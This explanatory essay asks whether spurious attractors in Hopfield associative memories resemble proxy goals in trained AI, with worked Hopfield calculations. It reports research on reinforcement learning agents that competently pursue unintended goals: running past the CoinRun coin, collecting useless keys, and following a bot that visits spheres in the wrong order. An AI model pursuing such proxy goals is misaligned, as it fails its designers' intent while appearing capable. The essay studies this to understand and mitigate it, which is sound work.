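# Whether Spurious Attractors in Associative Memories Model Proxy Goals in Trained AI

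## Associative memories, learned goals and what is being compared

An associative memory is a neural network that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and recovers a whole pattern from a partial or damaged one. Such a network usually also acquires stable patterns that nobody stored, and some damaged inputs lead it to one of these instead of a stored pattern. Something that looks similar happens in AI systems that learn by trial and error. Designers reward a system for one thing, but after training it competently pursues another that coincided with the rewarded thing during training. In both cases, the learning procedure runs as designed but produces a stable result that nobody intended.

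Few researchers have explicitly compared spurious attractors with unintended goals in trained AI. The comparison is appealing partly because associative memories are much simpler than trained AI systems, and partly because the two fields share terms, although they use them to mean different things. Physicists have analysed associative memories mathematically since the 1980s and know a good deal about where spurious attractors come from and how to weaken them. If unintended goals arose in the same way, some of that knowledge might carry over.

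### Patterns, energy and attractors

The classic associative memory is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. Each neuron is either on or off, and a connection with a positive or negative strength links each pair. To store a pattern, the designer raises the connection strength between neurons that are in the same state in that pattern and lowers it between neurons that are in different states. Storing another pattern adjusts the same connections again. Recall starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern. Each neuron in turn adds up the signals from the others and switches on or off according to the total, until no neuron changes.

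Each state of the network has what physicists call an energy, a number computed from the connections. This energy never rises as the neurons update, so the changes eventually stop at a local minimum, a state where switching any single neuron would not lower the energy.

Such a resting state is an attractor, a state or small set of states that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The designer hopes that each stored pattern will be an attractor with a basin wide enough to include damaged copies of the pattern.

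A spurious attractor is an attractor that was never stored. It arises because all the patterns share one set of connections, so a blend of several patterns can also be a local minimum. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023), a paper on Hopfield-like networks, treats these blends as a known obstacle to recall but also describes a setting in which they help. If the designer has only imperfect examples of an underlying pattern and stores those, the network can settle into a combination of them that approximates the underlying pattern fairly well, which is what the designer wanted. A spurious attractor is therefore not necessarily harmful.

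### Goals that training did not intend

In trained AI, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the trained system to pursue, and a proxy goal matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations although the training reward was correct. The system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which the paper provisionally takes to mean that a little extra tuning would get it to do so, and its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, with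 a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When a bot that always took a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy would have, even though its past reward was among its inputs. When its view was flipped upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a breakdown, not pursuit of a proxy goal, because the agent could no longer act competently towards any goal.

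These cases differ from specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing, because the reward here is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and illustrates misgeneralization with an agent that ignored a coin and went to the place where the coin used to be.

A second experiment by Shah and colleagues shows more clearly where a proxy goal can come from. Agents in a small grid world gained reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them. They could also collect shields, which gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.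 The 25-step episodes gave too little evidence to distinguish "collect shields when there are monsters" from "collect shields".

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes such failures to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment. A spurious correlation in this sense is a regularity in the training data that fails elsewhere, while what physicists call a spurious attractor is a state of the network, so the shared word is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

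Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is enough that an observer can view the system's behaviour as doing some task well, even if the system contains no internal representation of a goal.

### Why an attractor looks like a goal

The two fields can be compared using a definition of optimization that covers both. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections is an example, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. A team building a house is another, because if someone removes a wall, the team puts it back. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where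 they all come to rest.

Flint points out that this is what the theory of dynamical systems calls a system with one or more attractors. The essay does not discuss associative memories, but they and their spurious attractors easily fit the definition. A network that settles into a pattern nobody stored, and returns to it when someone flips a few neurons, is moving towards a small target set from a larger basin despite disturbances. If the target set counts as a goal, the network has acquired a goal that its designer never intended.

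By this criterion, a ball in a bowl is also goal-directed. Philosophers discussed this objection long before it appeared in the AI literature. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is plainly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which is not. He calls the difficulty of telling them apart by their dynamics the equilibrium problem.

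Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, but replies that optimization comes in degrees. Gravity brings the ball to the bottom only if nothing blocks the way. A robot tasked with getting the ball there could also get it past a barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance and optimizes more strongly. There is a continuous range of systems between these two. Small changes to the robot's memory can also redirect it to a different target, whereas no microscopic change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint doesn't claim that every optimizing system is a goal-directed agent, and gives a growing tree as an example of one that isn't. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from researchers working on the mathematical foundations of agency, similarly accepts that attractors are optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting class.

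This is a reasonable defence of a definition of optimization, but it doesn't support the step from "attractor" to "goal" that the analogy depends on.

One could try to repair the step by counting only some attractors as goals. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies a goal with an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, roughly one that needs a continuing flow of energy to keep going. That rules out the ball. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that it also rules out the moving patterns they studied in Lenia, a computer-simulated world with no overt energy variable. Some of Lenia's patterns hold their shape and turn away from regions that give them no information. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of a basin is enough to measure goal-directedness. Heylighen's rule is also hard to apply to an associative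 memory, which comes to rest at a minimum just as the ball does, but whose "energy" is a bookkeeping number unrelated to the power the computer draws.

Two papers also question whether any definition could settle the matter. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and argues that whether a system counts as goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, no test can show which systems really have goals, but a test applied the same way to every case can still distinguish between them.

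### The changed-consequences test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter standard than convergence. Under this changed-consequences test, an agent is something that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

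Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two figures swap and a mouse that is after the cheese switches to going left. It would also switch if the ice changed instead, so that the mouse usually slipped to the opposite side. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would keep turning right in both cases, but an observer who saw only the original set-up could not have told the two mice apart.

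Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a thermostat fails the test, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a trained policy generally fails once its weights are frozen, while the training process that produced it passes. In the discussion of the online post *Discovering agents*, a co-author distinguishes "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, from systems that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A critic objects that the test is hard to apply to physical systems, because it isn't clear whether something like a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The co-author replies that the test is mainly useful for identifying which experiment would decide whether a system is an agent, even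 if nobody can run that experiment yet.

However, a system's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues stress in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. Language models can pick up new information from a prompt without changing their weights. The test can therefore be applied both during training and while the finished system runs, and the results may differ.

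It also matters which consequence of the behavior changes. The sphere-visiting agent kept following the wrong bot despite being penalized for it, so at that stage it was not adapting to reward. This doesn't show whether following the bot was itself a goal. To find out, we would have to change how the agent's movements affected its distance from the bot and see whether it found another way to keep up.

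An ordinary Hopfield network fails the test while it runs, because its next state depends on its connections and present state, not on what the recalled pattern goes on to cause. Its spurious attractors also fail it at the storage stage, because the storage rule sets the connections from the patterns alone, regardless of what the spurious attractors do. A proxy goal has at least a claim to inherited agency, because training kept the behaviour for the reward it brought.

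### Three things that people call attractors

Some of the confusion comes from using one word for three things, which the sphere-visiting agent can illustrate.

While the agent moves about, its network's activity might settle into a state and return to it after a disturbance. That state would be an attractor in the sense that applies to associative memories, where a network reaches an attractor while running with its weights fixed.

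During training, an algorithm adjusted the weights until they stopped improving much. People also call the final setting of the weights an attractor, or a basin in the landscape of possible settings. Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization at the level of these settings. Two settings can do equally well in training but behave differently in new situations, and chance and the biases of the training method decide which one training produces. In an associative memory, a single setting of the connections holds both the stored and the spurious attractors, and recall does not change the connections. A spurious attractor is therefore not a poor setting of the weights that training ended up in, although it is easy to picture both it and a proxy goal that way.

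Finally, the outcome in the world can converge, as when the agent ends up beside the bot from many starting points and despite obstacles. Flint's definition applies to this convergence. Most evidence for proxy goals is also of this kind, and it does not show that anything inside the network converged. A policy that computes each action only from what is currently in view has no running state that could settle, but it may still bring about the same outcome every time.

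The comparison with spurious attractors concerns the states a network reaches while it runs, not the settings of its weights, although the weights determine which of those states are stable. Outcomes in the world can serve as evidence, but we need a separate argument to draw conclusions about attractors inside the network from attractors among those outcomes.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be put to a small memory network, a game-playing agent or a language model:

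1. What converges? The answer should name a running state, a setting of the weights or an outcome in the world, and say what disturbance it survives.

2. Where did the unintended thing come from? In an associative memory, stored patterns interfere with one another because they share connections. In the grid world, training failed to distinguish two goals. An analogy that holds only at the level of "nobody intended it" is much weaker than one in which the causes match.

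3. Does it pass the changed-consequences test, and if so, during training, while the system runs, or both?

4. What does overload or removal do to it? For an associative memory, load is the number of stored patterns divided by the number of neurons, and capacity is the most the network can store before recall fails, by some stated criterion of success. Removal means unlearning, which is changing a trained network so that it loses a particular pattern, piece of knowledge or habit. Its usual price is collateral damage, the loss of things that it was meant to leave alone, and one suspected cause is entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside the network. Unlearning has a fairly direct counterpart in trained AI systems. Load is harder to carry over, because there is no agreed way to count the goals that a set of weights contains.

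## A sixteen-neuron network that recalls a pattern nobody stored

Some associative memories are small enough to check by hand. *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) gives an example with sixteen neurons and three stored patterns. The network also settles into a fourth pattern that nobody stored. Checking this requires the exact rules of the Hopfield network, which take only a few lines to state.

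### The rules and the energy

Each neuron has a state, +1 for on or −1 for off. Let sᵢ be the present state of neuron i, xᵢᵏ its state in stored pattern k, and N the number of neurons. To store p patterns, the designer sets the strength of the connection between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (xᵢ¹xⱼ¹ + xᵢ²xⱼ² + … + xᵢᵖxⱼᵖ)

and gives no neuron a connection to itself. Each product is +1 if the two neurons match in that pattern and −1 if they differ, so every pattern casts one vote on every connection. This is the Hebbian rule. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, traces it to Donald Hebb's proposal of 1949 that joint activity leaves lasting changes in the connections between neurons. No single connection contains a readable copy of any pattern.

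To run the network, pick a neuron at random and add up its input,

hᵢ = Jᵢ₁s₁ + Jᵢ₂s₂ + … + JᵢNsN.

The neuron takes the state +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its current state if the input is zero. The network then repeats this with another neuron, one at a time, until no neuron changes.

The energy of a state is

E = −½ × (the sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all i and j).

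The factor of one half corrects for the sum counting each pair twice. No update can raise E. When neuron i updates, only the terms containing sᵢ can change, and because connections have the same strength in both directions, those terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The neuron flips only if its state has the opposite sign to its input, so a flip changes this quantity from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. If the neuron does not flip, the energy stays the same. Sixteen neurons have only 65,536 possible states, so the energy cannot keep falling forever and the network must come to rest.

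As Dehghani stresses, the proof depends on symmetric connections and on updating one neuron at a time. If two neurons joined by a negative connection are both on and always update at the same moment, both switch off, then both switch on again, and they never settle. The proof guarantees that the network stops at some local minimum, but not that the minimum is a stored pattern.

A second way of writing the energy shows why. Define the overlap of the present state with pattern k as

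mₖ = (1/N) × (x₁ᵏs₁ + x₂ᵏs₂ + … + xNᵏsN).

The overlap is 1 when the state equals the pattern, 0 when the two agree on exactly half the neurons, and −1 when the state is the pattern's mirror image, with every neuron reversed. Substituting the Hebbian connections into the energy gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every state,

E = −(N/2) × (m₁² + m₂² + … + mₚ²).

A state that closely matches one stored pattern has a large squared overlap with it and therefore low energy, as the designer intended. But a state that overlaps moderately with several patterns can also have low energy, because the formula doesn't restrict overlap to a single pattern.

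Squaring also gives a pattern's mirror image exactly the same energy as the pattern. Kleinfeld (2021), in *Recurrent neuronal networks*, considers this a minor nuisance, since the designer can reserve one neuron as a sign marker and reverse the output whenever that neuron is off.

### "Walter, grey"

Hopfield and colleagues let the first eight neurons in each pattern stand for a name and the last eight for a colour.

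| Pattern | Neurons 1–8 | Neurons 9–16 | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern 1 | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − | Walter, white |
| Stored pattern 2 | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + | Walter, black |
| Stored pattern 3 | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + | Harold, grey |
| Mixture state | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + | Walter, grey |

White and black are exact opposites, and grey matches each of them on four of the eight neurons. The mixture state takes the majority value of the three patterns at each neuron. In the first half, two patterns encode Walter and one encodes Harold, so the result is Walter. In the second half, white and black cancel out, so the result is grey.

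The mixture state agrees with pattern 1 on all eight name neurons and four of the eight colour neurons. With twelve agreements and four disagreements, the overlap is (12 − 4)/16 = 1/2. The count is the same for pattern 2. The mixture state agrees with pattern 3 on all eight colour neurons and four of the eight name neurons, so that overlap is also 1/2. The energy of the mixture state is therefore −8 × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = −6. The three stored patterns have zero overlap with one another, so each has an energy of −8 × 1 = −8, which is lower than that of the mixture state.

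The state is nevertheless stable, because every neuron's input favours the value the neuron already has. The inputs are easier to calculate without the factor 1/N, which the 1983 paper also omits. Leaving it out multiplies every input by sixteen but doesn't change which neurons flip. Each stored pattern then pushes each neuron towards the pattern's own value with a strength of 8, which is the overlap times sixteen. On four of the neurons, all three patterns push the same way, which gives 24. On the other twelve, two push one way and one pushes the other way, which leaves 8. Subtracting 3 from each total, because no neuron has a connection to itself, gives inputs of 21 and 5 towards the neuron's current value. No neuron flips, so the network recalls a grey Walter that nobody stored. For comparison, every neuron in a stored pattern has an input of 13.

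Hopfield and colleagues call associations like "Walter, grey" "illogical" but perhaps "plausible", since they come from correlations among the stored patterns. They point out that this association does not come from a chain of reasoning in which Walter goes with white, white goes with grey, and so Walter goes with grey. They think it would be more stable if the two names resembled each other, as "Harold" and "Harry" do.

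Checking the possibilities shows that this network has exactly fourteen resting states, and even at this size, more of them are mixture states than stored patterns. Three are the stored patterns, three are their mirror images, and the other eight are mixture states, one for each way of choosing between a pattern and its mirror image for each of the three.

Mixture states are much more fragile than stored patterns, though. Suppose someone flips neuron 3, one of the twelve weakly held neurons, which have an input of only 5. The energy rises from −6 to −5.375. Neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6 now all have inputs that would flip them, and whichever updates first decides the outcome. If neuron 3 does, it flips back and the network returns to "Walter, grey". If one of the others does, the energy falls to −5.5, then to −6.375 and then to −8, and the network ends up at "Harold, grey". So the mixture state recovers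 from a flip of a weakly held neuron only one time in four. It always recovers from a flip of one of the four strongly held neurons. A stored pattern in the same network recovers from any two flips.

### Adding neurons and patterns

The figures from the small example extend to large networks. If each neuron takes the majority value of three random patterns, the result differs from pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both differ from it, which happens for a quarter of the neurons. The overlap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and the energy is −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. With N = 16, these energies are the −6 and −8 found above.

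Five or seven patterns can combine in the same way, but an even number cannot, because their values would sum to zero on some neurons. The number of possible mixtures grows fast with the number of stored patterns. In a network of 1,000 neurons, twenty stored patterns form 1,140 sets of three, each with eight sign choices. That makes 9,120 three-pattern mixture states, hundreds of times as many as the stored patterns.

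Storing more patterns in a network makes mixtures a bigger problem, but only up to a point. The limit comes from crosstalk, the disturbance that the other stored patterns cause while the network is recalling one of them.

When the network is in stored pattern 1, the input to each neuron is a signal of strength 1 towards the correct state, plus crosstalk, the sum of small contributions from all the other patterns. The overlap between two random patterns is typically about 1/√N in size, positive or negative. Adding up the contributions of p patterns gives a random disturbance with a standard deviation of about √(p/N), the square root of the load. At a load of 0.01, the disturbance is typically a tenth of the signal and rarely matters. Dehghani shows a simulation at a load of 0.045, with 18 random patterns in 400 neurons. Starting with 28% of one pattern's neurons flipped, the network recovered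 the pattern perfectly.

By this rough estimate, about 0.4% of neurons would have an input of the wrong sign at a load of 0.138, but the estimate leaves out feedback. Each neuron that flips the wrong way changes the overlaps with the other patterns, which adds to the disturbance on the rest. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, included this effect and found that recall fails abruptly. Just below a load of 0.138, the network settles into a state with only about 1.5% of its neurons wrong, but just above it, no stable state close to the stored pattern remains.

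The figure of 0.138 assumes random, unrelated patterns, with on and off equally likely, and a very large network that uses the Hebbian rule and updates without random noise. It also counts recall as successful when a few neurons are wrong. If every neuron must be right, the limit is N/(2 ln N) patterns, a result that Amit and colleagues credit to Weisbuch and Posner. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 72 patterns instead of 138. Changing the rule for setting the connections matters even more. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (Rooke, Krotov and colleagues, 2026) notes that other choices of pairwise connections allow up to about 2N patterns. The sixteen-neuron network works despite a load of 3/16, or about 0.19, because its three patterns have zero overlap and so cause no crosstalk when the network recalls one of them.

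Above the limit, the network still settles, usually into a spin-glass state, which is a spurious attractor that does not closely resemble any stored pattern. The name comes from disordered magnetic materials whose atoms freeze into irregular arrangements. Amit and colleagues found spin-glass states at every load they analysed, including loads below the limit. Above a load of about 0.05, these states have lower energy than the stored patterns, although the network can still recall the patterns from a good cue until the load reaches the limit.

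Amit and colleagues found that three-pattern mixture states are stable only below a load of about 0.03, well under the limit of 0.138 for stored patterns. Weaker inputs explain most of the difference. In a large network, three quarters of the neurons in a three-pattern mixture have an input of only 1/2 towards their present state, compared with 1 in a stored pattern, so they can withstand only half the disturbance. Because the disturbance grows with the square root of the load, the mixture should tolerate about a quarter of the load that a stored pattern can. That gives a limit of about 0.035, which is close to the exact result. Mixtures of more patterns disappear at still lower loads.

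| Load | Patterns in 1,000 neurons | Three-pattern mixture states | Stored patterns | Spin-glass states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Fewer than 30 | Stable | Stable, lowest energy | Stable |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 30 to 50 | None | Stable, lowest energy | Stable |
| 0.05 to 0.138 | 50 to 138 | None | Stable | Stable, lowest energy |
| Above 0.138 | More than 138 | None | None | Stable |

So as the load rises, mixture states multiply and then vanish, while the stored patterns remain. Anyone who uses mixture states to support an analogy that treats unintended goals as a symptom of overcrowding would therefore need to specify which part of this range they mean. Random noise in the updates can also eliminate mixture states while the stored patterns remain. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), an earlier paper by the same three physicists, found that with few stored patterns, mixture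 states lose their stability at 0.46 of the noise level at which recall breaks down.

### How general mixture states are

These thresholds come from a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous. *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks* (Gayrard, 2025, revised 2026) later constructed mixture states explicitly and proved that they are local minima, provided that the number of patterns grows no faster than a constant times N/ln N. At that rate the load shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so the theorem applies well inside the region where Amit and colleagues had found mixtures to be stable.

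The recipe also covers unequal votes. In one kind of mixture, two patterns set every neuron on which they agree, and a majority vote of three other patterns sets the rest. The mixture has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the first two patterns and 1/4 with each of the other three. "Walter, grey" is a simpler case, in which two patterns set the name and a third sets the colour. Gayrard conjectures that the recipe yields every local minimum at sufficiently low loads.

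Mixtures also form in two newer types of associative memory, where the energy depends on a higher power of the overlaps, or on their exponential, instead of the square. A strong overlap with one pattern then counts for far more than moderate overlaps with several, which lets the network store many more patterns. It also makes mixtures shallower. A three-pattern mixture is 3/4 as deep as a stored pattern with the square, but only 3/16 as deep with the fourth power. Gayrard proves that mixtures nevertheless remain local minima, up to a number of stored patterns that grows with network size in much the same way as the number up to which the stored patterns themselves are stable.

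All these networks have neurons with only two states, which affects whether mixtures of stored patterns are stable. Roudi and Treves (2003), in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, studied neurons whose output is zero below a threshold and then rises in proportion to the input. Mixtures of two or three patterns were almost never stable. The exceptions occurred when the stored patterns had only two values and a large share of the neurons were active. When the patterns had three levels of activity, a simulated network of 10,000 neurons that began with a blend of three patterns always ended in one of them. Roudi and Treves conclude that stable mixtures are "almost a pathological feature" of two-valued patterns. Nicoletti, D'Amico and Negri (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation*, studied a different model, where each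 neuron is an arrow of fixed length that can point in any direction. They found that equal mixtures were unstable at every noise level when the network stored few patterns.

This weakens the case for expecting mixture states elsewhere. Most artificial networks today have units with graded outputs, so they resemble Roudi and Treves's neurons more than Hopfield's. They may still have spurious attractors, since they are trained differently and on different data. But sharing one set of connections among many patterns is evidently not enough to produce stable mixtures.

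### Whether the mixture state is a goal

A spurious attractor can be the target of an optimizing system under Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*. "Walter, grey" is a weaker case because its basin in the sixteen-neuron network is thin. In large networks with few stored patterns, the energy barrier around a mixture state grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a mixture state fits the definition about as well as a stored pattern does.

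The changed-consequences test gives a different result. Suppose the sixteen-neuron network controls a warehouse cart, and each resting state triggers one action. "Walter, white" sends the cart to the left aisle, "Walter, black" to the right aisle, "Harold, grey" to the loading bay and "Walter, grey" to the charging point. One garbled cue often leads the network to "Walter, grey", so the cart goes to recharge. Someone who saw this often enough might well say the cart was trying to keep its battery full.

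Now an engineer swaps two wires, so that "Walter, grey" sends the cart to the loading bay and "Harold, grey" sends it to the charging point. Given the same cue and the same order of updates, the network still settles into "Walter, grey", and the cart goes to the loading bay with an empty battery. Storing the three patterns again after the swap would not help, because it would produce the same connections. The policy, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, is here the rule that leads from a cue to a signal on one of the wires, and the swap does not change it.

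The cart carries a camera, so ending up in the wrong place changes the next cue and perhaps the next action. But the network would respond to the new cue just as it would have before the swap, so its policy hasn't changed even if the cart acts differently.

The stored patterns fail the test in the same way. If the engineer had swapped the wires of "Walter, white" and "Walter, black", the network would still have recalled both. So although the designer intended the stored patterns and not the spurious attractor, neither kind of state is a goal of the network. An agent with a proxy goal differs from the network, at least if it would find a new route to its proxy when the effects of its actions changed.

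One could reasonably reply that an associative memory might be part of a larger system that uses whatever pattern the memory recalls as a target. A recalled state can drive behaviour. Kleinfeld describes an experiment in which Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to lick at one place on a virtual track. When they stimulated about ten neurons that were normally active at that place while the mouse was still on an earlier part of the track, the mouse licked more. Kleinfeld regards the result as consistent with attractor networks but not as a strong demonstration of them. The experiment shows a state triggering an action, which the wires on the cart also do, but using a state as a target requires more than that.

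The network could serve as the memory of a robot that faces sixteen tiles, each black on one side and white on the other, and a row of levers that turn them. The memory settles into "Walter, grey" and holds it. To treat that pattern as a target, the robot needs to compare the tiles with it, know which lever turns which tile, and use this knowledge to reduce the mismatch. With a fixed table of levers it would still fail the test, because if someone rewired the levers, it would go on pulling the old ones. It also has to notice what each pull does and update the table. Such a robot would arrange the tiles into a pattern nobody stored, and would find a new way to do so after the rewiring. That would be a real case of a spurious attractor supplying an unintended goal.

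The memory would select the pattern and restore it if a few neurons flipped, which would help the robot keep the same target over a long task. Other parts of the robot would make the comparison, choose the levers and learn. If a printed card showing the same sixteen symbols replaced the memory, the robot would behave the same way until something damaged the card. To show that an attractor plays this role in a trained system, an experimenter would therefore need to show that changing the network's state changes the outcome the system brings about, and that the system adjusts how it reaches the same outcome when its actions have different effects.

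## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

The best-known example of a proxy goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a single coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and as OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains, the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one large set and test it on others. OpenAI used the game to measure how well an agent's skill carries over to new levels. Later experiments showed that an agent can keep its skill in new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

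### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right. They tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had demonstrated this kind of failure in a trained agent before.

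A low score on the new levels could also have meant that the agent had lost its skill, so Koch and colleagues looked at how each attempt ended. They counted a failure of skill if the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end, and a failure of goal if it reached the end without the coin. They counted neither if the agent bumped into the coin on its way, so the number of goal failures understates how often the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

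The team then trained more agents, placing the coin at a random position in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. Goal failures became rarer as this share rose, and even 2% was enough to cut them to roughly a third.

In another of their games, the proxy was a means to the reward. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it already had.

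Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. Their agent also went to the end of the level. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins by accident. When they instead trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, it learned to go for the coin wherever the coin was, even far outside that range.

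### How many coins a random runner collects

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. On its own, this figure suggests that the agent goes for the coin more often than not.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues used a baseline that ignored the screen and switched at random between three actions, all of which moved it to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Most of the standard agent's coins can therefore be explained by coins lying in the path of anything moving right. The standard agent did 3.63 percentage points better than the baseline. Given so many levels, this difference is probably not chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins, since an agent that avoids monsters and pits survives longer and so passes more coins. They also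 watched the agent play and found that it would jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

The number of coins collected is also a poor measure of skill if a random runner collects almost as many as a trained agent. A better measure would be how often each reaches the far end alive.

The paper mainly presents a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The method collected images from 50 of the new levels, without rewards, and produced two guesses at the true reward. A person chose one, and the agent trained further in the new levels using that guess as its reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. This is an improvement over the standard agent, but that agent had no extra training in the new levels. Turning back is much better evidence that the agent seeks coins than the percentage is, because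 a random runner would never do it.

### When the random seed chooses the goal

In CoinRun, the agent could choose between an object and a place. Koch and colleagues also tested agents that had to choose between an object's colour and its shape, and found that they generally followed colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

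They first noticed that the original set-up shrank the agent's view of the screen, which made a line-shaped object disappear about half the time and a gem only about a fifth of the time. To fix this flaw, they built a small maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so it was easy to see whether an agent had kept its skill.

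When offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the earlier work. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. All these agents had the same training procedure and did equally well at the original task.

The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. A green line looks just like the training line in the green grid, but it is much harder to make out in the red grid, where the yellow gem looks more familiar. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore depend on which grid the agent happened to learn to use. When the researchers removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split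 roughly evenly between them.

This explanation is incomplete. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red grid showed anything. They expected no ambiguity, but the agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

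Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trains a large model only once cannot tell whether its behaviour in new situations is typical of the training method.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes the CoinRun problem. A level distinguishes a proxy goal from the intended goal if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward on the intended goal by more than a set amount. It does not distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the far right does not distinguish the goals, but one with the coin on a side platform usually does.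 The paper defines a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" as a change from training to deployment in which distinguishing levels become more common. The dangerous case is a change from almost no distinguishing levels to almost all levels being distinguishing.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels and stops within some margin of the maximum. It states that training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin.

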